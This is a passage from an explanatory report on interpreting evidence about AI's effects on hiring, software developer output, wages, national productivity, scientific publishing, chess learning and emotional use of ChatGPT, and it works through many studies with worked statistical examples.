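The effect of price competition depends on the correlation between ability and cost, which was 0.19. If abler workers had lower costs instead, they could underbid the others, and employers would often hire them without knowing how good they were. The cost estimates have an obvious flaw, because more than a quarter of workers appear to have negative costs, as if they would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers who accept low pay to build a reputation, a motive the model leaves out. That motive will probably get stronger if employers come to rely more on reputation.

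### Tests, interviews and work histories

The most doubtful assumption is that nothing replaces the letter. Galdin herself suggests alternatives in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from her business school, Tuck: live conversations, live tests, and hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. If such methods revealed ability as well as letters used to, most of the change in who gets hired would disappear.

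Interviews would also take time. Interviewing 63 applicants for ten minutes each takes more than ten hours, which makes little sense for a $100 coding task but may be worthwhile for a permanent post. An employer could interview only workers with a good record, and the shift towards reputation on Freelancer.com suggests some might. That would make it harder for newcomers to get work, and in Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84% of applicants had never been hired on the site.

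In the model, employers as a group are slightly better off without signals, so they have no reason to pay for a replacement. But a single employer who tests applicants can hire an able worker at the new, lower wages. If all employers test, able workers can charge more again, and employers lose that advantage while also paying for the tests. A study of one employer's new test could therefore exaggerate what employers would gain if they all tested, just as a study of one applicant exaggerates the gain from AI letters.

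*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which applicants can also provide evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. Even when employers can still identify every able applicant, the market can be worse off than it would be without AI. When weak applicants can easily imitate a good application, able ones have to produce a much more impressive one to stand out, and this extra work can outweigh the time AI saves. More capacity for work trials can even leave employers with less information, if AI companies respond by selling to weaker applicants who want to blend in. Vaccari shows that these outcomes are possible but does not estimate how likely they are.

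There are signs in 2026 that employers are looking for replacements. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) describes a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. More than half had added an extra human interview. *Employers favour skills tests over resumes amid hiring 'confidence crisis'* (Tilo, 2026) reports a preference for tests, although more than half of hiring professionals were not fully confident that their screening finds the best candidates. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) describes another Greenhouse survey, in which 89% of British and Irish employers believed they had rejected real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated.

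These surveys make it likely that something will replace the letter, but they record only what employers say they do, not whether those employers now hire better people. Using AI to read the applications may not help much. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that automated screeners preferred some models' writing regardless of how good the candidate was.

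The loss to a market probably depends on what else employers can find out cheaply. Freelancer.com displays every worker's reviews, which serve much the same purpose as references, but someone applying for a first job has no such record. An employer who wants to know more about such an applicant will usually have to pay for a test or an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate with their own model that AI letters reduce efficiency by up to 0.8% for the entry-level posts in their experiment.

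## Work records: faster tasks, total output and pay

Everyone can finish more work at the same time, whereas only one applicant can get a given job. If an AI assistant helps every programmer write more software, total output could therefore grow by as much as studies of individual programmers suggest. In practice it has usually grown by much less, because finishing a task faster is only one step towards a finished product, a pay rise or a larger economy.

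In experiments, AI usually speeds up single tasks or improves the results. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, though over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem. AI improved everyone's performance and closed three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a 2026 trial with 105,934 Swedish women, in which radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer mammogram readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without AI. In a 2025 trial, however, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with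 the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### From code to finished software

Programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, they save changes in bundles called commits. They then open a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to a project, which colleagues can review. Eventually they package a version for users, called a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used such records for more than 100,000 developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

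The table below shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works on a task alone and submits the result.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
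| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Adding up the rows gives the study's best-known result, that AI raised coding activity (commits) by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The comparison is a little unfair because autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so they add 34 points to the first figure and nothing to the second. Without them, the increases are about 145% and 30%. The totals also combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, and the release figures cover only the minority who had recently released something. But the same steep decline appears within each of the first two columns, so it is not a result of adding them together.

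These percentages are averages of each developer's own change, which can differ from the change in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise from 101 to 112, or 11%. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had been writing about three quarters of all commits. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives a total increase of roughly 70%, instead of 109%. So even before any bottleneck, an accurate average for users would overstate the effect on their combined output.

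The gain is harder to find at later stages. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. If attention is the limit, one developer's successful app partly takes users from another's, as a translator with an AI-written cover letter takes a job from a rival. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves and improvements to existing apps, so they do not show that the extra code was useless.

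### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

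The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers were merely gaming the target but, as He and colleagues point out, the checks don't measure what the added code was worth.

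In their main estimate, AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46, which is less than the doubling. This estimate compares developers with colleagues in the same month, so it removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's output at once. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither result is statistically significant, though both methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

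Some of the difference between 1.46 and 2.09 may be unrelated to AI, and some may be spillover, for instance if automated reviews let everyone start on the next piece of work sooner. Data from a single company cannot show how much of the difference is spillover, just as a trial in a single market could not show this for the translators.

Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works today but is difficult to maintain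 in three years.

The results of the two studies are consistent. Demirer and colleagues also found large gains in pull requests, which are an intermediate product. The study by He and colleagues did not follow the work through to releases or revenue, so pull requests could have doubled while what customers received rose much less.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in coding could become a small gain in releases. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then

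releases per year, compared with before = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes 36% of the time and becomes 2.8 times faster, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, and releases rise by 30% (1/0.77 = 1.30). The 36% share is an illustration chosen to fit the result, and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate it. It is not far-fetched, since Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the development process. With a share of 30%, releases would rise by 24%.

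The next table adds a second invented number, that review takes 30% of the time.

| What AI speeds up | Time per release | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 2.8 times faster | 77% of before | 30% |
| Coding, until it takes no time at all | 64% of before | 56% |
| Coding, 2.8 times faster, and review, twice as fast | 62% of before | 62% |

Once coding is 2.8 times faster, doubling the speed of review does more for releases than making coding instantaneous, but someone who measured only coding speed would conclude the opposite.

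Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. Its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra review, while above one, enough code can replace any amount of review. The value that best fits the autocomplete results is 0.25, which is close to the first case. With their other fitted value, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. They chose these two values to match five data points and call the exercise suggestive, so 0.25 is better evidence that the stages depend heavily on each other than of exactly how heavily.

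A bottleneck in a team can also make the results of a trial on individuals misleading. Suppose five programmers each write four changes a week and share a reviewer who can approve 20. One of them gets an AI assistant and writes eight. The reviewer now receives 24 changes and approves 20 of them, picked at random. On average, the programmer with AI gets 6.7 changes approved, up from 4, and the other four get 3.3 each. In a trial comparing them, AI would appear to double a programmer's approved work, although the team still produces 20 changes a week. If all five get the assistant, each will again average four approved changes.

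### Firms and workers' pay

Evidence about whole firms is mixed. Imas describes a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Another study used data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) by 4%. An executive could easily overlook a gain of 4%, so the two results may not conflict. But much of the European study's period came before ChatGPT, and a firm may also raise its sales per worker by taking customers from competitors, which adds nothing to national output.

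Even if a firm gains, its workers' pay may not rise. The best data on this come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation, so the study does not rely on people's own estimates of how their pay changed.

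Chatbot users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 4% more if it did not. But they had already earned that much more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how users' and non-users' earnings had changed since that month, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. They detected no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

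This result is less surprising given that the average time saving was only 3% in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). If employers had passed all of that saving on to workers, earnings would have risen by about 3%, enough for the new estimates to detect, but if they had passed on half, the 1.5% rise would have been too small to rule out. Employers may also have kept the gain as profit or passed it on to customers through lower prices. The records contain no company finances after 2022, so finding no pay rises does not show that productivity stayed the same.

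Workers who changed occupation are an exception to this stability. Chatbot users became somewhat more likely to change occupation after ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Some would probably have moved to better-paid work anyway. Too few users changed occupation to affect the average.

In the surveys, about 85% of users spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. One person's time saving can also create work for someone else. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A study of only the students would measure the time they saved on homework and miss the extra work for their teachers.

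### What the Danish comparison leaves open

Comparing users with non-users cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept". To look for such effects, they also compared workplaces. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss more people than others. Jobs for people early in their careers had declined in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but the firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline.

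That comparison would still miss a change that happened at every workplace. For example, even employers that had not adopted AI might have stopped hiring juniors because they expected it to replace them soon. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore looked at all 11 occupations together and found that their share of hours and earnings in the economy stayed stable at 20%. This makes a large common effect unlikely, although a fall in one occupation could have offset a rise in another.

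They also use a model to argue that chatbot users can affect other people's pay only if something changes for the users themselves, and nothing had changed for them. The argument works where pay follows individual output. It is weaker for teachers, whose pay depends on a collective agreement, because an agreement can raise or cut pay equally for users and non-users. Almost all non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, but people may not notice that they missed a pay rise they would have received without chatbots.

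Together, these checks are good evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours in Denmark up to the end of 2024. Most of the coding agents in the GitHub data came later.

### From a task to the national economy

To predict the effect on a whole economy, economists often start from a rule known as Hulten's theorem. The gain from speeding up a task is approximately the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of total cost. The result is a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, including labour and machines. A blog post, *AI Economics* (adhikars11, 2026), writes the rule with four factors:

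gain ≈ share of wages paid for tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where using it is worthwhile × labour's share of total cost × saving per task

Suppose AI can help with tasks that account for 20% of wages, using it is worthwhile for a quarter of those tasks, wages are 60% of total cost, and AI saves 30% of the labour on each task where it is used. The overall gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Even if no one makes mistakes or wastes time, the gain is much smaller than the 30% saving typical of the experiments, because that saving applies to only 3% of the economy's costs.

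The result depends heavily on the first two factors. If AI can help with 40% of the work and is worth using for half of that, the same saving per task produces a gain of 3.6%. A better experiment on a single task would not show which figure is right.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and, according to Hazan's *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026), predicted that total factor productivity would rise by about 0.53% over ten years, or 0.05% a year. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on experiments with early chatbots and on judgements from that time about which tasks AI could do. Most estimates in circulation in 2026 are higher. The executives in the survey that Imas describes expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5% a year. Hazan also cites Bontadini and colleagues, whose central estimate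 is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

These figures are not fully comparable. Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more computers for each worker, while total factor productivity counts the computers as an input. But this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of up to twentyfold. The newer estimates are also based on more use of AI, or more benefit from it, than Acemoglu assumed.

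The rule counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new drugs and kinds of software that were previously too expensive to write. It also assumes that the organisation of work stays the same. Hazan recounts that electric motors, introduced in the 1880s, did little for measured productivity until the 1920s, after factory owners had replaced multi-storey buildings designed around steam power. An economist who multiplied the saving from one motor by its share of costs in 1890 would have missed most of the eventual gain.

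Other omissions make the rule too optimistic. It accounts for tasks that AI leaves unchanged, and in the coding example it gives the same answer as the bottleneck arithmetic. Saving 64% of the time on 36% of the work reduces the total by 23%, enough for 30% more releases. But the rule leaves out work that AI adds elsewhere, as it did for the reviewers. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, a business software company, in which people spent 37–40% of the time AI had saved them on checking and correcting its output. If the experiments left out that checking, a predicted gain of 0.9% would shrink to a little under 0.6%. The rule also assumes that people put the time they save to equally valuable use, as the British government assumed its civil servants would with their 26 minutes a day.

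### Reading national statistics in the other direction

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the economist Torsten Slok as saying that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", which echoes Robert Solow's 1987 comment about computers. Some readers conclude from such remarks that AI does not help the people who use it. This inference from the economy to individuals is the reverse of the error in the British press release, and it is closely related to the ecological fallacy.

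A real benefit might change the national figures very little. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. Suppose they used it for a tenth of their hours and saved 30% of the time on that work. The saving would be 0.41 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 1.2% of all hours. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which other changes in the economy could easily hide.

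National figures can even fall while AI helps every user. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It adopts AI and assigns five of them to redesign its procedures and train the rest. The other 95 each produce 4% more, so total output is 98.8 units. Official statistics show a 1.2% fall in output per employee because they include the five employees but not the value of the better procedures. When the five return to their old jobs, output rises to 104 units or more, and the statistics overstate that year's growth. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson (2026), who helped develop the idea, warns that for some technologies the understatement can last well beyond a decade.

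According to Syverson, US labour productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s to about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If AI were responsible for the whole increase, its effect would already be near the top of the range of predictions. But the increase began when spending on AI was still small, and when unusually many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses.

Syverson also found that productivity had accelerated more in the sectors that use AI most, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Leaving out retail, where productivity rose sharply with little AI use, more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping the sector that fits worst is risky.

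A change in who is working can raise the average too. The Nightly points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Average productivity then rises even if nobody produces more. Imas concluded in March 2026 that the latest national figures showed signs of AI, which may be right. But inferring from the 2.2% that AI makes individual workers more productive is the same kind of mistake as inferring from flat figures that it does not. The experiments are much better evidence about AI's effect on individual workers.

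### Delay or a lasting bottleneck

There are two main explanations for the gap between large gains on tasks and small gains in total output. One is delay, because firms need years to reorganise before the benefits appear. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, typically attract heavy investment before they produce measurable productivity gains. The other is a lasting bottleneck, because whatever AI cannot do continues to limit output, however good AI becomes at the rest.

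Some evidence from individual workplaces supports the idea that gains from AI take time to appear. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the gain was about 50% three months after a developer adopted AI and about 100% after nine months. In the European study of firms, each additional percentage point of spending on training was associated with a much larger productivity gain from AI. Releases on GitHub rose gradually after adoption, and the estimates stop at week 30, so some software started with AI may not have been ready by then.

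The history of electricity and computers is weaker evidence for a delay than it seems, because people remember technologies whose benefits eventually arrived and tend to forget those whose benefits never did. Like the critics of social media, people who expect a delay need to make a prediction that could prove false. For example, they could predict that firms that reorganised early will pull ahead of firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing.

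The evidence for a lasting bottleneck includes the apps that found no additional users, since faster coding does not give people more time to try them. The age of the code also matters, and many large organisations depend on old software. AI adoption raised pull requests by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase not clearly different from zero.

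But a bottleneck can move to a later stage. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and pull requests by 11%, about 30% as much. With supervised agents, commits rose by 109% and pull requests by 65%, or 60% as much, so the agents had removed much of the obstacle at the pull request stage. Releases rose by 28% as much as commits with autocomplete but by only 19% as much with the agents, which suggests that work piled up later in the process. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer recommends that firms make teams smaller and shift resources to those later stages.

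Present evidence suggests that software development does have a bottleneck, but that it has moved over time, and the shift to automated review could move it again. Following the early adopters for longer would help show whether the gap between their commits and their releases comes from delay or from a bottleneck. If releases catch up with commits after two or three years with the same tools, the gap was mostly delay. If releases rise only when AI takes over another stage, such as testing or deciding what to build, waiting would not have closed the gap.

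## Publication databases, usage logs and surveys

People who adopt an AI tool early are rarely typical of their profession, because they chose to adopt it. The same problem affects the largest collections of data on AI use, such as databases of scientific papers and the logs that chatbot companies keep. These cover millions of people, often over years rather than weeks, but the most ambitious or the loneliest may have been the most likely to choose to use AI. Some sources also lack a denominator (a count of everyone to whom an outcome could have happened), and many have no data on people who don't use AI.

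### Scientists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers.

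A language model trained for the task identified the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. It scored 0.875, on a scale where 1 means no errors, when checked against experts' judgements of 1,320 papers. It labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. If it wrongly rejected even 1% of the rest, it missed about 410,000 more. That would hardly affect the averages for non-AI papers, but the true adoption rate would be more than twice the measured rate.

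In the study by Hao and colleagues, "AI" mostly means methods of analysis, such as neural networks and even principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. A chemist who drafts every paper with ChatGPT but doesn't mention it counts as a non-user. When they looked separately at papers published since 2023, they found similar patterns, but that period was too short to follow anyone's career. The career results are therefore weak evidence about AI assistants.

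They also counted scientists as AI users if they had published at least one AI paper. Prolific scientists are more likely to be counted, since every paper is another chance to qualify. Suppose that AI has no effect on productivity, that each paper has a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, and that half of all scientists write 10 papers in their careers and half write 100. About 7% of the first group and 53% of the second will have at least one AI paper. The AI users will average 89 papers and the others 40, so the users will appear 2.2 times as productive.

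A fairer comparison matched 11,019 scientists who started using AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it.

| Advantage of AI users | All scientists | Matched scientists, in their tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 202% | 9.61% |
| Citations per year | 384% | 24.45% |

Most of the original difference therefore probably comes from who uses AI. Hao and colleagues believe AI contributes to the remaining advantage, but acknowledge they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Two scientists with equal citations after three years may still differ in ambition or in the laboratory they have just joined. To be matched as a non-user, a scientist also had to avoid AI for the rest of their record, which is harder for someone who publishes a lot.

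Even if AI caused the 24% gain in citations, the gain might not hold if every scientist used it. Each citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so the average paper could get 24% more citations only if reference lists grew by about as much. Some of the users' gain is probably attention that other scientists lost.

The finding of earlier promotions has a similar weakness. The study treats the last author of a paper as the team's leader, and AI papers had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. An author picked at random would be last 18% of the time in the smaller team and 14% of the time in the larger one, so shorter author lists alone could make some promotions appear earlier. Most of the difference in team size was in junior authors, with 31% fewer scientists on AI papers who had not yet led a team. If AI is replacing junior researchers, some people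 may never have started a career in science, and the comparison of careers would exclude them because it includes only people who published in more than one year.

### Whether science is narrowing

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They picked 1,000 AI papers from a discipline at random, found their average position and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated all of this 1,000 times. The median distance was shorter for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Each distance depends on one outlying paper, so they also measured how evenly the papers were spread over topics. AI papers were more concentrated on that measure too.

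This result compares two sets of papers and does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Any method suits some subjects better than others. Papers that use electron microscopes probably also cover a narrower range of subjects than papers that don't, but the microscope allowed scientists to study subjects that nobody could study before.

The formula for mixing two sets of stories also applies to papers. When AI papers are 0.75% of the literature, two papers drawn at random are both AI papers about once in 18,000 draws, so the similarity of AI papers to each other can barely affect the literature's overall diversity. But that share has grown quickly, and the effect would grow faster than the share.

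AI could narrow science more if it drew researchers away from subjects with little data. AI papers were more common in topics whose papers often used words like "data" and "dataset", and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. The measure is partly circular, since AI papers are likely to mention datasets. A better test would follow topics over time to see whether those with little data lost researchers faster once AI had spread. It would also have to include scientists who don't use AI, who might move into the neglected topics or follow AI users into the crowded ones.

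Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as "lonely crowds" of scientists working on popular problems without engaging with each other. But a tool that is useful in many fields would produce the same pattern, because a biologist and a geologist who both cite a paper on neural networks have little reason to cite each other. The papers citing an AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than usual, which fits this second explanation better.

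It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range of topics would do. In the same data, subfields with a wider range were cited no more than others and were no more likely to produce work that changed the direction of research.

### Novel papers in a narrower literature

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, June 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared about 698,000 AI papers with 430,000 others from 2004 to 2024, adjusting for field, year, number of authors and other factors. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for citing an unusual combination of journals, and 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused.

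Both findings can be true, because Ding and colleagues judged the novelty of each paper, while Hao and colleagues measured how far a set of papers spreads. If 100 biologists apply the same image-recognition model to photographs of cells, each paper may cite an odd mixture of biology and computing journals and score well for novelty, but the 100 papers will lie close together. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI similarly made each story more novel while making the stories more alike.

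The score for unusual citations may also exaggerate AI's contribution. Ding and colleagues point out that anyone who applies a computing method to biology has to cite both fields, so much of the result may be mechanical. New phrases are a better test in this respect. Papers that applied an existing AI model were only 2.3 points more likely than non-AI papers to introduce one, while papers that modified a model to suit the problem were 10.2 points more likely. The advantage in unusual citations may also shrink as adoption grows, because a combination stops being unusual once enough scientists use it.

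Some disagreement remains even at the level of individual papers. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower "disruption" scores, which suggests that they more often extended existing lines of research than replaced them. Ding and colleagues did not use this measure. Like the citation gap, their results do not establish that AI caused the difference, because scientists who like crossing between fields may be more willing to try AI.

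### Chess players who ask for feedback

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied selection into use with data on 52,000 players from the chess website Lichess. After a game, any player can ask a program far stronger than any human to assess every move. The site doesn't show who requested an analysis, so they used 403,010 games against bots, where the request almost certainly came from the human. Players requested feedback after 21% of their wins but 11% of their losses, and better players were more willing to study their defeats.

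Players who had analysed more of their losses went on to play more accurately, as if they had learned from the feedback. Riedl and Bogert then tried to remove the effect of motivation. They predicted whether a player would ask for feedback, using facts that should affect access to it but not skill, such as whether the player had discovered the feature and how many games other people had analysed that day. They treated the part of a player's feedback use that these facts did not explain as a stand-in for motivation. When they included it in their estimate of how feedback affects accuracy, the benefit disappeared.

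They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without the AI. This assumes that players' discovery of the feature is unrelated to their motivation, which is doubtful because keen players probably explore the website sooner. The main estimates also cover only 8,304 players, since the method cannot use data from players who analysed all or none of their games. The result is a good reason to distrust the raw association but weaker evidence that feedback is useless.

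Riedl and Bogert also claim that AI widens the gap between strong and weak players, because each AI analysis was associated with almost twice as much improvement in the stronger half of players as in the weaker half. This estimate is not corrected for motivation. If the motivated players would have improved anyway, the gap would have widened without AI too. Riedl and Bogert argue that the gap widens whatever the cause. That is fair as a description, but it doesn't show that removing the AI would make players more equal.

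Their evidence about the variety of chess openings has a better design than a comparison of people who chose feedback with people who didn't. They measured how varied the openings were each day and compared the 15 days before each of 42 website updates with the 15 days after. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates that involved the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. It hardly changed after dates picked at random. The measure includes games by people who never use the feature but may copy those who do.

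The updates came about every three weeks, so the days after one update were often the days before the next. The fall was also barely statistically significant, though it was larger and clearer over 30 days. If the fall is real, it may not be a loss. Players who learn that an opening is bad will stop using it, so chess will become less varied as people play better.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

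*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, combined usage logs, a survey and a trial. An automated system searched over 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, for signs of emotional involvement such as expressions of affection or pet names. The survey received 4,076 replies, and 981 people completed the 28-day trial.

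Combining logs with a trial helped to show how selection can mislead. In a separate sample of about 399,000 conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were 3 to 10 times as common when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned who would use voice and found no clear evidence that it increased these signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone with only the logs might have concluded instead that speaking to a chatbot makes people emotionally involved. The trial might have missed some of the effect of voice, though, because many participants had to discuss assigned topics.

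Some variables measured in a randomised trial are not themselves randomised. People who used ChatGPT for longer during the 28 days were lonelier and socialised less at the end, but they chose how long to use it, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more. Self-selection could therefore explain the association between heavy use and loneliness, just as it could explain a pattern in usage logs.

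The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, participants on average became less lonely and socialised less, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. As with the companionship trials, the questions the result can answer depend on the choice of comparison, and this trial can compare voice with text but not using ChatGPT with not using it.

Emotional use was also very uneven. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most showed most of the signs rarely or never, but a few showed them in over half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these few, and a trial of ordinary size might include hardly any of them.

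### From a weekly rate to a number of people

OpenAI's logs are large enough to count rare events. The estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) refer to people who used ChatGPT in a given week. The last column of the table shows these estimates multiplied by 800 million, a late-2025 figure for weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
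|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats a calculation by the magazine Wired that about 2.4 million people may be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot before their relationships, school or work. That matches the sum of the last two rows, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one sign, and adding the rows counts them twice.

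The system also makes mistakes, and these matter more when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide and that the system detects 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of all users. Of the 1.2 million people flagged, about 480,000 will be false alarms, and the system will miss another 80,000 who are planning suicide.

A weekly rate also doesn't give the number of people affected in a year. That number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people show the signs every week, to about 62 million, if different people do each week. The rate can also change without any change in people's mental health. If 200 million users without these signs stopped using ChatGPT, the rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.20%, because the same 1.2 million people would be a larger share of the remaining 600 million users.

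Even a perfect count of people in distress would not show how many people AI had harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because of it. Suppose that all 1.2 million really are at risk, and that without ChatGPT 5% of them, or 60,000 people, would need emergency care within a month.

| Effect of ChatGPT | Share needing emergency care | Number of people | Compared with no ChatGPT |
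|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 4% | 48,000 | 12,000 fewer |
| It makes no difference | 5% | 60,000 | No change |
| It harms | 6% | 72,000 | 12,000 more |

The logs would show the same 1.2 million in all three cases. The 12,000 is also a net figure, since ChatGPT could help 30,000 people and harm 18,000. ChatGPT might also change how many people become distressed. If 1.1 million of its users would have been distressed without it, ChatGPT would have added 100,000 cases, and if 1.3 million would have been, it would have prevented 100,000.

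To estimate harm, researchers need to know what happens to similar people in distress who don't talk to ChatGPT, or who talk to a different version of it. Comparing rates of distress among users and non-users would not be enough, because distressed people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

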